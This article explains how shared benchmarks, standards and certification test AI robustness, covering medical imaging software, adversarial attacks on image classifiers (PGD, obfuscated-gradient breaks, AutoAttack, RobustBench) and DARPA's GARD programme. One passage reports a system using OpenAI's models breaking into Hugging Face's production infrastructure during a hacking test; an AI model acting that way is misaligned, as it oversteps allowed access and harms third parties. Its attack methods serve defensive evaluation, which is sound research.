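# Industry standards, certification and shared testing for AI robustness and interoperability

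## Why robustness and interoperability need more than one organisation

Robustness in artificial intelligence is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are distorted, unusual or crafted by an attacker. Interoperability is the ability of systems from different makers to exchange information and work together without custom engineering for each pair. Since the 2010s, researchers, companies, standards bodies and governments have developed shared ways to achieve one or the other, including common test sets, published standards, certificates, communication protocols and outside audits. These all take time and money. A company could instead test its own product and publish the result, but an ordinary purchase shows the problem with doing so.

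Suppose a hospital wants software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays, and two companies offer it. Both report high accuracy, but only the makers have tested their products. One company measured accuracy at a specialist clinic with new equipment, the other at a general hospital, and they used different thresholds for calling an X-ray "suspicious", so their figures can't be compared. The figures also don't cover the hospital's concerns about robustness: the old portable X-ray machine, the patient who could not stand straight, and the rare tumour that looks like a scar. Robustness also includes handling adversarial inputs, which somebody has deliberately chosen to make a system fail, though these are a smaller worry in radiology than in spam filtering. The software must also be interoperable with the hospital's systems, so that it can take images from the archive and put its findings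 on the screen that radiologists already use.

Real products do differ this much. In a study published in *Radiology* in 2026, Maiter, Taylor, Metherall and colleagues ran commercial lung cancer devices side by side on X-rays from primary care. According to *Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection*, a news report on the study, some devices detected more tumours than the radiologists' reports had, others detected fewer, and every device added false positives. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* noted that agreement between devices was minimal. Different products often flagged different patients, so two hospitals with the same patients but different software would call back different people.

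To choose well, the hospital needs a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of commercial AI software performance*, built one for two radiology tasks, using images from seven Dutch hospitals. They did so because clinical centres rarely have the staff and resources to compare several products before they buy, as they explained in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI*. Oxipit, one of the vendors that took part, says in *Lung nodule AI comparison* that the vendors had no control of the data. The results for one task, estimating a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, are on a public leaderboard, Project AIR's *commercial AI for bone age prediction on hand XR*. Seventeen products were eligible and the team validated nine. Several vendors declined to take part, as Diagnostic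 Imaging's *Study four out of seven AI algorithms offer better lung nodule detection* reported. The test also measured the software working alone, although most such products are meant to assist a radiologist. Both are limits, but refusal is the more serious one for a buyer, who learns nothing about a product whose maker declined.

### From standard to certificate to accreditation

Most hospitals will never run such a comparison and rely on paperwork, which begins with a standard. A standard is a published document of agreed requirements, methods or formats, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. DICOM, the common format in which scanners from different makers store and send medical images, is an interoperability standard. Other standards specify how to test a product or how a company should manage risk. Conformity assessment is any procedure for checking that a product, process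 or organisation meets stated requirements, whether the maker or an outsider does it. Certification is an independent body's written statement that it has found the requirements met. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent.

A standards body writes the requirements, a certification body checks the product against them and issues the certificate, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. A hospital that trusts the certificate is therefore trusting three organisations, none of which made the product.

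For medical devices, legislation sets the requirements and there is an extra step after accreditation, which *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) describes. In the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring states), national accreditation bodies accredit the conformity assessment bodies, and a government authority then designates them. In Great Britain, the accreditation body is UKAS, which the Department for Business and Trade appoints and monitors, and the authority is the medicines regulator, the MHRA.

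A given product may not have been through all of this chain. Matthews and colleagues found 26 AI products on the European and British markets that analyse images of stained tissue, and 24 of them were self-certified. The older rules put such software in the lowest device class, so the maker could declare conformity without an outside review of the evidence. An EU regulation that has applied since May 2022 will probably put similar software in a higher class, where an outside body must review the evidence, but a transitional period lets older products stay on sale. Makers in Europe and Britain also did not have to publish their evidence, even in summary, whereas the US regulator publishes summaries of its decisions.

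Even with a full chain, the hospital would have only part of the answer it needs. A certificate is evidence that a product meets the stated requirements. It does not show which of two certified products will find more tumours, and it does not cover old X-ray machines unless the requirements do.

### Why a maker's own test flatters its product

A maker can honestly report a performance figure that is too high. The simplest cause is that the test images come from the same clinics, scanners and kind of patient as the training images, and the software has learned features that are reliable only in those settings. In pathology, Matthews and colleagues point to differences between sites in slide preparation, staining, scanner and image format that can impair an algorithm's performance.

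*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026), a review of research models for diagnosing Parkinson's disease, compares results on the developers' own data with results on outside data. One model that used voice recordings fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 means the model always ranks a patient above a healthy person and 0.5 is chance. A model that used handwriting had a balanced accuracy of about 82%, which fell to between 38% and 65% when its developers tested it on a language they had left out of training. But several brain-imaging models performed about as well on outside data, and one did slightly better. Because the drop varies, a buyer cannot estimate how a model will perform on outside data by subtracting a fixed amount from the developer's reported score.

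A maker that tests its own product can inflate the result through the choices it makes. Suppose a product's true accuracy is 90% and its maker tests it on five sets of 200 images each. Chance alone will move each result by about two percentage points up or down. If the maker publishes the best of the five, the expected figure is about 92.5%, even though all five tests were sound. The maker also chooses the measure, the threshold and when to stop improving the product against the test.

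An outsider could correct for this with enough detail, but such detail is scarce. Of the 26 pathology products, 11 had a peer-reviewed study on data from outside the development set, and only 4 of the 23 publications that Matthews and colleagues found were independent of the vendor. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* surveyed what the makers of 14 medical AI products disclose, and found results broken down by site for four products and by make of imaging device for one.

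Published averages can omit the cases where robustness is most in doubt. *From validation to public health impact* (2026), an article on software that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage, cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies in which the software caught 94% of the patients with disease and correctly cleared 89% of those without. Those figures exclude photographs too poor to grade, but a clinic with an old camera would want to know how the software handles poor photographs.

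### Who pays for a good test

A good test set is expensive because somebody has to collect the images, get permission to use them, and pay specialists to agree on the right answer for each. Once it exists, testing another product on it costs almost nothing. It clearly makes sense for organisations to share test sets, but they often don't.

Say that a test set costs 10 to make and is worth 4 to each of five firms. Together they gain 20 for an outlay of 10. A firm that pays for it alone spends 10 to get 4, so none will. If some of them split the bill and everyone may use the result, the sums are these:

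| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | – |

Three firms are enough to make the test set worth building. But a firm always does better by staying out of a group that would go ahead without it, so each has a reason to free ride by waiting to see whether three others come forward. If all five wait, nobody builds the test set and a surplus of 10 is lost. That figure doesn't include what hospitals and patients would have gained from a better comparison.

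Admitting only the firms that pay works for those firms but defeats much of the purpose, since the hospital wants to compare every product on the market. A public body or a buyer can pay instead. The US Department of Defense is a large enough buyer to do so, and the think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that it give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that they don't each have to build their own. FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also urged the department to move past vendor-led evaluations and set up a shared repository of benchmarks.

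If makers can see the shared test images, they can train their products on them, and the scores then measure memorisation. The Dutch radiology team kept its images confidential, so it can repeat the test for new products and updated versions. Competing firms therefore often need a trusted third party to hold the test set, since none of them can do it themselves.

Rare situations are a separate reason for organisations to pool test cases. Suppose an unusual condition appears in one X-ray in 20,000. A firm with 10,000 images has a 61% chance of having no example. Ten such firms with 100,000 images between them can expect five examples, and the chance that they have none is below 1%. The firms can usefully share the cases themselves. Adding up their failure counts would not help, because a failure of one product is poor evidence about another. Self-driving cars are the usual example of the problem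 with rare situations, because fatal crashes are so rare per mile that no single test fleet could drive far enough to count them.

### Attackers and the weakest product

Firms might jointly provide both a test set and a defence against attackers, but neglect affects the two differently. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good, something that many people can use at once, is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts, and a weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest does, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. In a correction, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the contribution of person i and X is what the community gets. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*,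 illustrated the three cases with a city wall. The wall's strength may depend on the builders' total work, or on its lowest point if that is where the enemy will come over. If there are several walls, only the highest one counts.

A test set is close to best-shot, since one good set serves everyone and four mediocre ones add little. Protection against misuse can be close to weakest-link. Someone who wants a language model to help with a crime needs only one model that will do it, and safeguards differ between developers. The most careful developer's effort then does little for the public, because the attacker can use another developer's model. The weakest-link rule fits less well when the attacker has a fixed target. A criminal who wants to fool one particular hospital's software gains nothing from the weakness of another product.

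Hirshleifer found that people provide too little of the good under all these rules, but that the shortfall is smaller under weakest-link and larger under best-shot. Nobody can free ride under weakest-link, because anyone who slackens lowers the level for everyone, including himself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play games under each rule and observed the predicted pattern.

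Varian's analysis is less comforting. Suppose two firms contribute to a weakest-link good, and one would want a level of 8 while the other would want 5. If one firm is at 3, the other gains nothing by going above 3. At any common level from 0 to 5, neither firm wants to move alone, so the first firm never gets its 8. The firm with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the maximum level. When firms' costs differ, adding more firms makes things worse, because the highest cost in the group sets the level and a larger group is more likely to include a firm with a very high cost.

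In Varian's model, a court can steer firms to the better outcome in the stable range by setting a level of due care and making a firm pay for the other's losses only if it fell below that level. Meeting the level is then each firm's best choice when the other meets it, and announcing the level gives both firms a shared target. A published standard could do the same for AI, provided that courts, buyers or regulators penalise falling short. The model assumes that every contributor suffers when the system fails. A developer whose weak safeguards hurt only strangers has less reason to improve them, so the real shortfall in care is probably larger than the model suggests.

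Varian also added an attacker, with success depending on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the cost of effort relative to what is at stake is lower for the defender than for the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If it is higher, the defender has to do everything he can. Pooling knowledge of attacks lowers the cost of defence for every firm, but a public pool may also lower the cost of attack, so sharing attack methods requires more care than sharing X-rays.

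### Network effects and the reluctance of large firms

Interoperability by definition involves at least two parties. A vendor can improve its tumour detection alone, but it needs an archive's maker to disclose the interface before its software can exchange data with that archive. A common format, if makers accept it, also removes the need for a separate connector between each pair of them.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) explains why makers may not accept a common standard. It starts with the telephone, which is worth more to each subscriber when more people have one, an example of a network effect. In the paper's model, a customer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to her by itself and v(y) is the extra value of a network that she expects to have y users. If two products are compatible, y counts the users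 of both; otherwise it counts only the users of the one she buys.

If a network with 90 users connects to one with 10, each user of the small network gains 90 new contacts and each user of the large one gains 10. Customers of both firms benefit, but the large firm loses the advantage of having the bigger network. In Katz and Shapiro's model, all firms have equal shares of sales once their products are compatible, so the large firm would lose share and may block compatibility even when society as a whole would gain from it. Small firms and newcomers favour compatibility, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. An industry-wide standard is more likely if firms can share costs and compensate one another.

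A joint standard needs every firm's consent, but one firm can build an adapter against another's wishes. Adapters are therefore a way around a market leader that refuses to cooperate, though Katz and Shapiro show that a small firm can have too strong an incentive to build one when most of its gain comes from customers taken from the rival. Their model covers a single period and does not cover how a standard ages, and they warned that it was too early to draw policy from it.

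Liebowitz and Margolis objected that many supposed network externalities are ordinary effects that owners and contracts can handle. The owner of a network, for example, has an incentive to charge and connect people sensibly. A hospital can already use its purchase contract to require an open interface. This is enough for a large hospital group, but a small hospital facing a dominant supplier has much less bargaining power.

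### Competition between AI companies

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this sort of reasoning to AI companies. Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. They argued that each of these incentives is weak in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and its makers may not know either. Much of the harm falls on third parties, and regulators lack the information to set rules that are neither too strict nor too lax. If being first also brings an advantage, a company that cuts its spending on safety gets ahead, and its rivals cut theirs to keep up. They all end up in roughly the same positions but with riskier products, which each of them likes less than if nobody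 had cut.

They put this as a game between two companies. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both develop carefully, *b* when it alone is careful, *c* when it alone is careless, and *d* when both are careless, and let *p* be the probability it gives to the other being careful. Being careful is the rational choice if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the invented values *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, care is worth 3*p* and carelessness 3*p* + 1, so carelessness is the better choice however much the companies trust each other. If buyers can see which company skipped its tests, and *c* falls to 2, carelessness is worth *p* + 1. Trust then matters, because care is better whenever *p* is above one half. Askell and colleagues list five things that help: more trust (*p*), more to gain from mutual care (*a*), less to lose from being careful alone (*b*), less to gain from being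 careless alone (*c*), and a worse result when everyone is careless (*d*). A shared benchmark affects *c*, because it exposes the firm that cut corners, and an outside check on a rival's claims affects *p*. Their proposals included coordinating on particular benchmarks, building datasets together and opening more of development to oversight.

Secrecy and free riding are obstacles to cooperation between organisations. A company's datasets and code are hard to separate from its product plans, and some of them would be dangerous to release. A firm that arrives late can also use the leader's research without having paid for it.

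Outsiders tend to overlook competition law as an obstacle to cooperation. It is meant to stop rivals from making agreements that hurt customers, such as fixing prices, and an agreement on how much to test before a release, or how fast to go, can look similar. Askell and colleagues therefore wanted joint research only where it would promote competition and comply with the law. They also stressed that companies that cooperate on a level of safety still compete over everything else. Katz and Shapiro had earlier noted that antitrust exemptions can make compatibility more likely by lowering the cost of achieving it. But they also gave the authorities reason to be suspicious, because firms can use a joint standard, or a royalty on every unit sold, to hold down output and keep prices up. It is still unsettled which kinds of cooperation the law should allow. In 2026 the think tank IFP proposed that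 the two US competition authorities, among other agencies, help AI companies counter adversarial distillation, in which one firm trains its model on the answers of another firm's model without permission.

The 2019 paper describes its argument as theoretical. The argument requires at least a moderate advantage to being first, and the paper acknowledges that latecomers often do better. Developers have since described their position similarly. By August 2026 the leading US companies were asking for rules, worried that without them a company that slowed down for safety would fall behind others that cared less, as Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI safety…right?* (2026) reported. "It's very difficult to shut down progress unilaterally," Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told the magazine. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,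 called for safety standards coordinated across developers and governments, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The companies' statements are weaker evidence than they look, since a company can blame its rivals for what it would have done anyway.

Askell and colleagues draw two historical comparisons. US nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and chemical companies have the Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is that a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties.

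### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers, however, know their own systems best. They have the training data, the internal versions, the records of past failures and the engineers who can explain them. An outsider often has only the finished product and a few weeks to test it. In the 2026 Tech Policy Press essay *AI systems are getting more powerful*, someone who helped set up an outside evaluation team admits that the team should have worked inside and alongside the leading laboratories, but had neither the funding nor the access to do so.

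The same essay includes a counterexample. In the summer of 2026, a system that used OpenAI's models broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the system's hacking ability. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it by itself, and OpenAI took another five days to work out that its own test was the source. Better access to a system therefore does not guarantee that its developer will be the first to notice what it has done. Similarly, in the lung cancer comparison, no maker could have found from its own data that rival devices flagged different patients, however well it knew its own device. Developers' better access is a stronger reason to give outsiders more access than to do without them.

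Slowness is a stronger objection. Askell and colleagues themselves doubted that slow, reactive regulation could cope with AI, and thought badly designed rules could increase the risk to the public. They added that companies can move to another country if they dislike one government's rules. A voluntary standard avoids some of these problems, but the people writing it still have to agree on a text, and the products may have changed by the time they do.

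The need for agreement also limits how ambitious a standard can be. If every member of a committee can refuse to sign, the committee settles on the highest level that its least willing member will accept, as in Hirshleifer's minimum rule. A careful firm may still go further by itself, but it will find this harder to justify to its investors once weaker rivals hold the same certificate. Better arrangements between the parties offer more hope. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), a study of cooperation between countries, found that for goods close to the weakest-link kind, there are arrangements that the parties will keep to without a world government to force them, and that leave them better off than acting separately.

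## Shared attacks and leaderboards for image classifiers, from 2013

Some of the earliest shared tests of AI robustness are for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Researchers built these tests after repeatedly finding that a defence could pass all its developers' tests and then fail as soon as someone else attacked it.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label they had chosen. They always found a change that a person could hardly see. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled them all "ostrich". They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

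Random noise is much less harmful than changes computed to fool a network. On handwritten digits, random noise caused no errors in one small network, while smaller changes computed for a different network caused errors on 20% of the digits. Some adversarial examples made for one network also fooled another that had learned from different pictures. A company therefore can't rely on keeping its model secret, because an attacker can compute the changes on his own model and try them on the company's.

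Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then found a simple, fast way to generate such pictures and also used it for defence (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). In this defence, called adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and teaches it the right answer for each.

### What robust accuracy measures

A test of this kind needs a limit on the attacker, who could otherwise replace the whole picture. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change within the limit. For *n* pictures *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ, it is

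(1/*n*) × the number of pictures for which *f*(*x*ᵢ + δ) = *y*ᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the attacker's change, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the picture, and ε is the limit on that change. The most common limit is ε = 8/255. A digital photograph stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attacker may change all of these numbers at once, raising or lowering each by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

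Nobody can try all the possibilities. The most common test pictures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Each has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 numbers. With up to 17 choices for each, the count of allowed changes to one photograph has about 3,780 digits. Testers search instead, usually with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

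*x*ₖ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*))).

*L* measures the model's error, and its gradient ∇*L* shows whether raising or lowering each number would increase that error. The attack changes every number by α in the direction that increases the error, and Proj moves any number that has passed the limit back to it.

If the search succeeds, it proves that the model fails on that picture, but if it doesn't, the model may be robust there or the attack may have been too weak. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that the measured figure is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Mathematical proofs give a lower bound, but it is often much too low. Just as a maker of X-ray software can make its product look better by choosing easy images, a researcher can make a defence look better by choosing a weak attack, and may not notice.

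### Attack code that anyone could run

Shared software removed one source of weak attacks. Free libraries such as CleverHans, Foolbox and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) offer ready-made versions of the popular attacks, so researchers testing a defence no longer have to write an attack from scratch, and two teams can run the same code. The libraries were of limited help in comparing defences, because users still had to choose the attack and its settings. Croce and colleagues also note that the libraries came without up-to-date defended models to compare against.

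A model's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of a leaderboard project's own documentation, gives an example in which a defended model classifies 92% of 50 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with no attack, 58% under Foolbox's version of PGD, and 52% under a pair of stronger attacks. An author who tested only with Foolbox would have unknowingly overstated the model's robustness.

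### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose defences from accepted papers that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, leaving out those with proofs. Because they tested nearly every such defence at the conference, they could not be accused of picking easy targets.

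Seven of the nine defences owed their apparent strength to obfuscated gradients. PGD uses the gradient to determine whether to raise or lower each number, so a defence that hides or scrambles the gradient can stop the attack without removing the adversarial examples. One defence replaced each brightness value with a string of ones and zeros (0.66 became 1111110000). Such a string changes in jumps, so it has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence unchanged to get the model's answer, but replaced it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Against defences that altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits stated in each paper.

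| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as its authors reported | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness as strings of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding or compressing the picture first (strongest version) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the picture towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that withstood the attacks, with accuracies of 47% and 15%, were both forms of adversarial training. In the second row of the table, adding the elaborate encoding weakened adversarial training.

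Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of a hidden gradient. One is that an attacker who sees only a model's outputs does better than one who can also look inside it. The second attacker can do everything the first can, so if he does worse, his attack is not working properly. Other researchers began to declare a defence sound if it showed none of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide their gradients without showing the signs. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the signs might not cover every case.

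Their more lasting advice was to use adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that, as researchers took this advice, the share of defences whose developers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team also tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, broke all of them, and found that most added no robustness.

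Breaking earlier defences had required new techniques, but Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many authors had reused an adaptive attack that broke some previous defence without changing it to suit their own. The team showed its results to the authors before publishing. Twelve of the thirteen replied, and all twelve accepted that the attacks worked. All thirteen defences failed, but the team had chosen them to illustrate different ideas, so the result can't be used as a failure rate for the whole field. Still, every defence had passed peer review, and nearly all had passed an adaptive test by their own authors, so neither check was enough. In 2025 researchers found that the robustness of published defences for language models had been overstated in the same way.

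### A fixed test for everyone

An adaptive attack takes time and skill, and two attackers may get different results. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a test with no settings for the user to adjust. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the classifier mislabel.

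The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with large steps to explore, check their progress at set points, and halve the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves have increased the error. The first uses the usual measure of error, which fails when a model is extremely confident because the gradient then rounds to zero. Dividing all of a model's internal scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it can make a failed PGD attack succeed. The second version uses a measure that such rescaling does not affect. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 changes per picture and doesn't use gradients, so hiding the gradient does not protect a model against it.

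Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Because they tested each paper's own models with one common procedure, the result is good evidence that self-testing overstates robustness in general, not only in the cases that experts choose to attack.

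Tramèr and colleagues had concluded a month earlier that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as the minimum test that any new defence should pass. Such a test is useful for ranking many models with little effort, but it can't establish that a particular model is safe from someone who has studied it.

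### The RobustBench leaderboard

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, around this division of labour. AutoAttack gives every model a standard score, and anyone may send in a stronger attack. If that attack lowers a model's score, the leaderboard adds the lower score in a separate column.

A model can enter only if its gradient is generally not zero, it involves no randomness, and it runs no search of its own while classifying. Zero gradients, randomness and such searches had most often made attacks fail without making models robust. The developers must have published a paper on the method and must provide the finished model so that the organisers can repeat the test. The organisers temporarily accept entries without the model, but label them unverified and may remove them. They admit that the rules could bias the leaderboard against defences that work in unusual ways,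 but they preferred a reliable test to one open to more kinds of model.

AutoAttack flags a score as possibly too high when Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% after the gradient-based attacks have run. The rule came from one of the thirteen defences in the 2020 re-test, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network and so makes the gradient useless. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, still more than double the 7.4% that the organisers found when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one.

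The RobustBench leaderboard made failed defences easy to see. In late 2020 its top score on CIFAR-10 was 65.87%. Two defences from leading conferences were near the bottom with less than 0.3%, beside an undefended model with 0%.

Progress since then has been slow. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 defended models on four of the project's leaderboards in July 2026. On the main one, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the newest of the 98 entries dated from 2024, and the best model classified 75.28% of the pictures correctly under attack. The leaderboard's code had gone 11 months without a change when Ecosyste.ms copied its documentation. Researchers still rely on the test, though. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the field's reference benchmark.

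Bunzel also calculated how much accuracy models lose on unaltered pictures when they are defended against attacks. RobustBench reports each model's accuracy on these pictures but not what an undefended model would have achieved. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of them correctly, against 99.5% for the best undefended model, but part of that gap comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or similar design, the average loss ranged from 3.5 percentage points on the easiest leaderboard to 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. About half of those comparisons use a similar design because no figure exists for the exact one. A buyer who expects few attacks may reasonably decide that the added robustness doesn't justify such a loss.

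### When the test becomes the target

AutoAttack's code and test pictures are public, so developers can adjust a defence until it does well. The leaderboard's recent top places may be an example. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a way to make a finished model more robust by suppressing small variations in its internal signals. Applied to the strongest model then available, it raised accuracy under PGD from 76.36% to 78.21%. The altered model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest in Bunzel's survey. The leaderboard project's own list, in the Ecosyste.ms copy, gives it 73.10%, which is lower than the original model's 73.71%. The figure is unexplained, but for other models the list uses the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, so a stronger attack has probably wiped out the gain. Nothing suggests that the developers set out to beat the test, but a method that happens to interfere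 with AutoAttack will rise in the ranking anyway.

Researchers also shorten the test to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of the four attacks, used a quarter of the images, and reported scores about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. Comparisons within the paper are still fair because every model took the same shortened test. But if only one of two models with close scores took the shortened test, the difference could reverse their order. The fourth and fifth models on the leaderboard, for example, are less than 0.4 percentage points apart.

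One response is to test the attacks as well. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which runs many attacks on the same models and ranks each by how close it comes to the best result that all of them achieve together. Another response is to reduce the work that adaptive testing takes. The benchmark in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) gives an AI system the source code of a published defence and 1,000 pictures, and measures how far it can lower the defence's accuracy. If AI systems learn to do this reliably, the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated will no longer hold, and a leaderboard could test every entry with an attack designed for it.

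The single limit of 8/255 is also a weakness. Suppose two models both have 60% robust accuracy at 8/255, but at 12/255 one keeps 40% and the other 5%. The leaderboard would rank them equally. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) makes this kind of objection to fixed limits and favours measuring accuracy over a range of limits.

### Fog, blur and other natural disturbances

A hospital with an old X-ray machine has more reason to worry about poor images than about an attacker who adjusts pixel values, so its software needs a different test. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced one called ImageNet-C, which applies 75 computer-generated versions of common image damage to photographs from the large ImageNet collection. The score is an average over types and severities of damage, because the test doesn't involve searching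 for the worst case.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the shared dataset was meant partly to stop researchers from picking the disturbances that suited them. The first result was that classifiers had become much more accurate between AlexNet and the later ResNet models but, relative to that accuracy, hardly more robust to image corruption. A defence that attackers had already broken still helped considerably against ordinary corruption.

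Adversarial robustness and robustness to image corruption are poor predictors of each other. In an example from the RobustBench documentation, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 74.4% of pictures correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three models with adversarial training classify between 22% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does improve accuracy when averaged over all types of corruption, but a buyer whose cameras work in fog would still have chosen badly by following the adversarial leaderboard.

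Like AutoAttack, ImageNet-C has aged. In May 2022 the RobustBench organisers added a newer set of corruptions that accounts for scene depth, partly because models may have overfitted to the old set. Critics quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* object that the benchmark treats every corrupted image as unexpected, whereas a camera with a dirty lens produces the same corruption all day and its software could adapt. They argue that ImageNet-C makes models look less robust than they are for such uses.

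### GARD and attacks in the physical world

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in use. Real attackers need not keep their changes within the 8/255 limit, and often they can't edit the image file at all. When DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), its example was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, though any person would still have recognised it.

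DARPA thought existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and that the usual measures of robustness might have little to do with security. It wanted defences against broad classes of attack, and tests built around realistic scenarios. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, researchers from IBM, Google, the University of Chicago, the non-profit MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies produced a set of public tools. One of them, APRICOT, is a dataset for studying adversarial patches, which are physical patterns that an attacker places in a scene to mislead object-detection software. Google contributed "test dummies", simple examples of common defences that developers can practise on.

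The centre of the collection was Armory, a test bed for running attacks against defences. Ten attacks and ten defences from different teams make 100 pairs, and nobody will test them all if each pair needs its own connecting code. Armory therefore requires every attack and defence to follow the format of IBM's ART, so each needs adapting only once, and 20 adaptations cover all 100 pairs.

Part of this work has outlasted the GARD programme. The original Armory now has a notice restricting it to GARD's own participants, and Ecosyste.ms recorded no change to its code for over two years. Its developers moved the work to Armory-library, a version for general users that installs with a single command and still runs on ART. ART never depended on GARD for its existence. DARPA (2021) described it as a platform that academics had been using to share tools with one another, and hoped to turn it into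 a definitive standard.

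## Scenario libraries and safety standards for self-driving cars, from 2016

DARPA's altered stop sign required an attacker, but a self-driving car can also crash in ordinary traffic, such as when another car pulls in too close or a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. Carmakers, simulator companies and governments have worked together on such situations for about a decade, and driving is now the field that has made the most progress in combining shared test cases, published standards and official approval. A calculation from 2016 shows why the industry could not rely on road driving alone to prove its cars safe.

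### The limits of test-driving

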